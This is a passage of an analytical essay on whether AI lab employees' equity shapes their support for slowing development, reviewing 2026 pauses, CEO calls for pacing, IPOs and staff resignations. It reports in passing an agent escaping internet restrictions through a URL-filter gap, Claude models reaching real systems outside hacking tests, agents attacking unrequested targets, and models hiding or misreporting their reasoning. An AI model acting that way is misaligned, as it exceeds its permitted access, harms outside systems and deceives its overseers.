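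On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026)). It had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* gives another reason besides the Hugging Face hack, which is that tests suggested OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the level the company calls "critical".

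"Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman told TIME that month, according to ThePrint. The interruption put some of OpenAI's momentum at risk, since Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. But the interruption was short. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and it released Astra itself on September 3.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. On September 20 an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that the agent's task was to look up information, that it exploited a gap in the filtering of web addresses, and that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and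 blocked them from using tools, until October 1. Customers could still use ChatGPT during the pause. OpenAI decided not to restart the run in which the incident happened and said it might pause again.

Anthropic took similar steps on a smaller scale. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests and found three in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

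Little is publicly known about how OpenAI's staff reacted to either pause. They probably didn't revolt as they did in November 2023, since that would have been hard to hide, but they may have grumbled or been relieved.

A shareholder had little reason to object, because pauses this short cost very little if the lab doesn't fall behind its rivals. At a discount rate of 10%, an eleven-day delay reduces the value of a stake by about 0.3%, or roughly $29,000 for the example employee. If she worked at OpenAI, such a pause would raise the expected value of her shares as long as it cut her 10% risk of catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points. If the lab also lost 1% of its value to rivals, the pause would have to cut the risk by about 1.2 points.

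The pauses could also protect the business, because a second, worse break-in might have driven away customers or led the government to restrict OpenAI's models. Some staff also had less to lose, or soon would, since OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of their shares in August. The lack of a visible revolt is therefore only slight evidence against the view that shareholders will resist a unilateral pause. It would be much stronger evidence if the pause had lasted six months.

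### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

Pachocki wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted the labs to slow down voluntarily and also favoured rules that would bind all of them.

Amodei followed on September 12 with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical group, going after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

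His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. He expects them to need government help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
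3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Of the three commitments, Anthropic's unilateral one costs its shareholders the least. Evaluators may find embarrassing problems, but they don't stop the company from training or selling models. The limits on speed could cost far more, but they depend on other labs accepting them too. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated version would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the earlier formula, he expects the retained value to stay close to 1.

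He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That is a long delay for a shareholder. At a 10% discount rate, a two-year delay would raise the value of a stake only if it cut the risk from 25%, the top of his range, to below about 9%, even if the lab lost nothing to rivals. If the risk is 10%, the bottom of his range, the delay could not raise the value at all. These figures overstate the loss to shareholders, because a slowdown postpones profits by less than a complete stop. Still, it's hard to explain his proposal as a way to make Anthropic's shares worth more, unless he thinks the risk is near the top of his range or expects a slowdown to also prevent costly accidents.

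Axios reported that Altman spoke in late July of a "need" to slow AI development. In the week of Amodei's essay, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, and suggested in an interview that the leading labs might be close to a pact (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, also supported Amodei's call.

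Some people doubted that the calls for a slowdown were sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because he thought China would not join one. An executive risks little by calling for a slowdown that the government has ruled out.

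### One listing postponed, another completed

In the same interview Altman said OpenAI was putting off its own listing because of "everything happening with safety". He argued that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. A private company can pause without its share price falling the same day, so postponing the listing makes a later pause easier.

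The delay also makes staff wait longer for a market in which to sell their shares. But safety was not the only reason for it. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, largely because SpaceX's shares had fallen soon after it listed.

A week after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Astra had been on sale for about two weeks and already accounted for about 13% of AI spending on Ramp, a platform that tracks companies' spending, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, said its users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

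These figures suggest that some customers would soon leave a lab that paused alone, but they don't show how many. Several investors told Reuters that they expected the lead among labs to change repeatedly, and that large companies change suppliers slowly.

Anthropic listed its shares two months after its chief executive had called for a slower pace. The listing was consistent with that call, because he had asked labs to slow down together and nobody had yet agreed to. Owners who wanted their lab to keep its competitive position would also be expected to list it. A founder who cared only about safety might have done the same, since Anthropic can't influence the frontier without money for computing power.

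### Leaving before the equity vests

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He signed the July statement and resigned in early September. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly.

The whistleblower had worked at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that employees' stock began to vest after six months (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been $4 million over four years, with an eighth vesting after six months, two more months of work would have earned him $500,000 in stock.

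Few other events that year involved anyone giving up so much for a belief. If he had mainly cared about owning capital before AGI, he would have stayed at least until November. Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but presumably after years of vesting stock.

He still owned equity in OpenAI, however, whose valuation had risen enormously since he began work there, and he may have had a chance to sell some of it. Losing his Anthropic grant was probably a smaller sacrifice than the one Daniel Kokotajlo had been ready to make at OpenAI. He criticised OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic, so his OpenAI shares probably don't explain his criticism of Anthropic. A slowdown across the industry would have delayed any payout from those shares.

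Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to later. He thought some colleagues' "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped them justify pressing ahead. He expected the race to distort people's judgement, and said less about the effect of their shares.

### Staying with a similar estimate of the risk

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He had also signed the July statement, and he stayed at the company.

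Nobody can tell from this whether Hubinger's equity influenced him. Staying lets an employee keep earning stock, but Hubinger also works on the problem he is worried about. If he thinks his research lowers the risk, he would expect leaving to make a catastrophe more likely as well as cost him money. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he could reasonably think his work made the danger worse. The two men could therefore agree about the risk, care equally little about money, and still make opposite choices.

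The timing of Hubinger's remarks is more informative, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for its IPO in June and staff waiting to sell had a financial reason to avoid alarming investors. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, also posted in support of Coxon. He wrote that companies kept building partly because of commercial pressure, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

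If Marks is right, people with larger stakes tend to be more worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if wealth made people complacent. But senior staff also know more about the newest models, and many joined when few outsiders took the danger seriously, so they might be even more worried if they had no shares.

Hubinger's estimate can also be compared with those in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom had no lab shares. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Hubinger's equity hasn't pushed his public estimate below theirs, but he is a safety researcher and was writing after four more years of progress. Research on conflicts of interest suggests he might also judge a particular model at his own lab more leniently than AI in general.

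### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

On November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it.

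Some insiders thought the labs could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models entirely. Staff also discussed whether to keep the most powerful models inside the company and sell only products built on them. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety.

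These models are very valuable commercially. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A lab that withheld such a model would give up sales, and would lose customers if a rival released something similar. If both labs held back comparable models for the same reasons, the effect would be closer to a coordinated pause in releases, even without an agreement.

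Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies were therefore saying they would accept some commercial cost, though neither said how much.

Anthropic's staff had a financial reason to keep these doubts private, because most of their stock was still locked up. Yet some people close to the debates described the problem to a reporter the same week the share price fell below the offer price. If many of them were employees with large stakes, this counts against the view that staff with valuable equity will resist a unilateral pause. But they spoke anonymously, so nobody can check what they owned. Any who worked at OpenAI had no listed share price to worry about. One or two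 well-placed critics can also make a debate sound more widespread than it is.

It is too early to tell whether the listing has led people to leave. Mills doesn't name anyone who resigned over these doubts, but departures often become public weeks or months later. Quitting would not release anyone from the lock-up. The listing should make it easier to resign in 2027, when staff can sell much more of their stock. If many then sell, leave and criticise the company, their equity probably helped keep them there or keep them quiet.

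### Scoring the events

The table compares what happened with the three views' predictions. "Cost" means the financial cost to the people who acted or spoke.

| Event | Who would slow down | Cost | Bearing on the three views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | All the labs, if it became necessary | Almost none | Fits all three |
| OpenAI's pauses | One lab | Under 1% of a stake if the lab lost no ground | Slightly against the capital-matters-more argument, if staff accepted them |
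| Amodei's plan | All the labs, except for the outside evaluators | Small until others agree | Fits both arguments about equity, and also a belief that slowing alone is useless |
| OpenAI's postponed listing | Nobody directly | A longer wait to sell | Unclear, because markets were also a reason |
| Anthropic's listing | Nobody | None; it brought in money | Fits the capital-matters-more argument, and also a safety-minded lab's need for funds |
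| Coxon's resignation | Both of his former employers | An entire unvested grant | Against the capital-matters-more argument |
| Hubinger's public support for Coxon | Nobody directly | Some risk to the share price | Against a strong tendency for equity to silence people |
| Staff doubts in November | Each lab separately | Some risk to the share price, but little to anonymous speakers' careers | Against the capital-matters-more argument, if the speakers own a lot |

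Staff most often supported slowing down when it applied to every lab, which was also when supporting it cost them the least money. This is consistent with all three views. The cases where someone gave up or risked money mostly count against the idea that wealth decides what people do, but they involve only a handful of people, who were unusual enough to make the news.

None of these events tests the worthless-shares argument well. A good test would require staff to choose a pause because it made their shares more likely to be worth something, even though they expected it to hurt their lab. People at the labs talked about extinction, control, rivals and China. They may also have been thinking about the expected value of their equity, but they rarely said so.

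### Wealth and danger grew together

Anthropic was worth $350 billion in the spring of 2026 and $1.5 trillion at its IPO. Over the same months, its staff learned that AI was speeding up its own development and that models at several labs had broken into other companies' systems. Their growing wealth may have made them less willing to slow down, while the evidence of danger made them more willing. We can see only the combined result, so an employee who moved from indifference to mild support for slowing down might have moved much further if her shares had not risen in value.

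The two changes also had a common cause, because better models both raised revenue and share prices and frightened people. Comparing opinions in January and November therefore can't separate the effect of money from the effect of evidence.

The staff whose views are on record also chose to share them. About nine in ten of Anthropic's employees did not sign the July statement at launch. Some will have opposed it, but others may have found it too weak, been on holiday, or avoided petitions on principle. Staff who were content with their lab's plans also had less reason to speak to Mills.

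No one has published lab employees' holdings alongside their views, and job titles are a poor guide to how much equity someone holds. The public list of 867 signatories would allow a better test. A researcher could find out when many of them joined, then compare staff hired just before Anthropic's valuation jumped in 2026 with those hired just after. If equity makes staff less willing to slow down, a smaller share of the earlier group should have signed.
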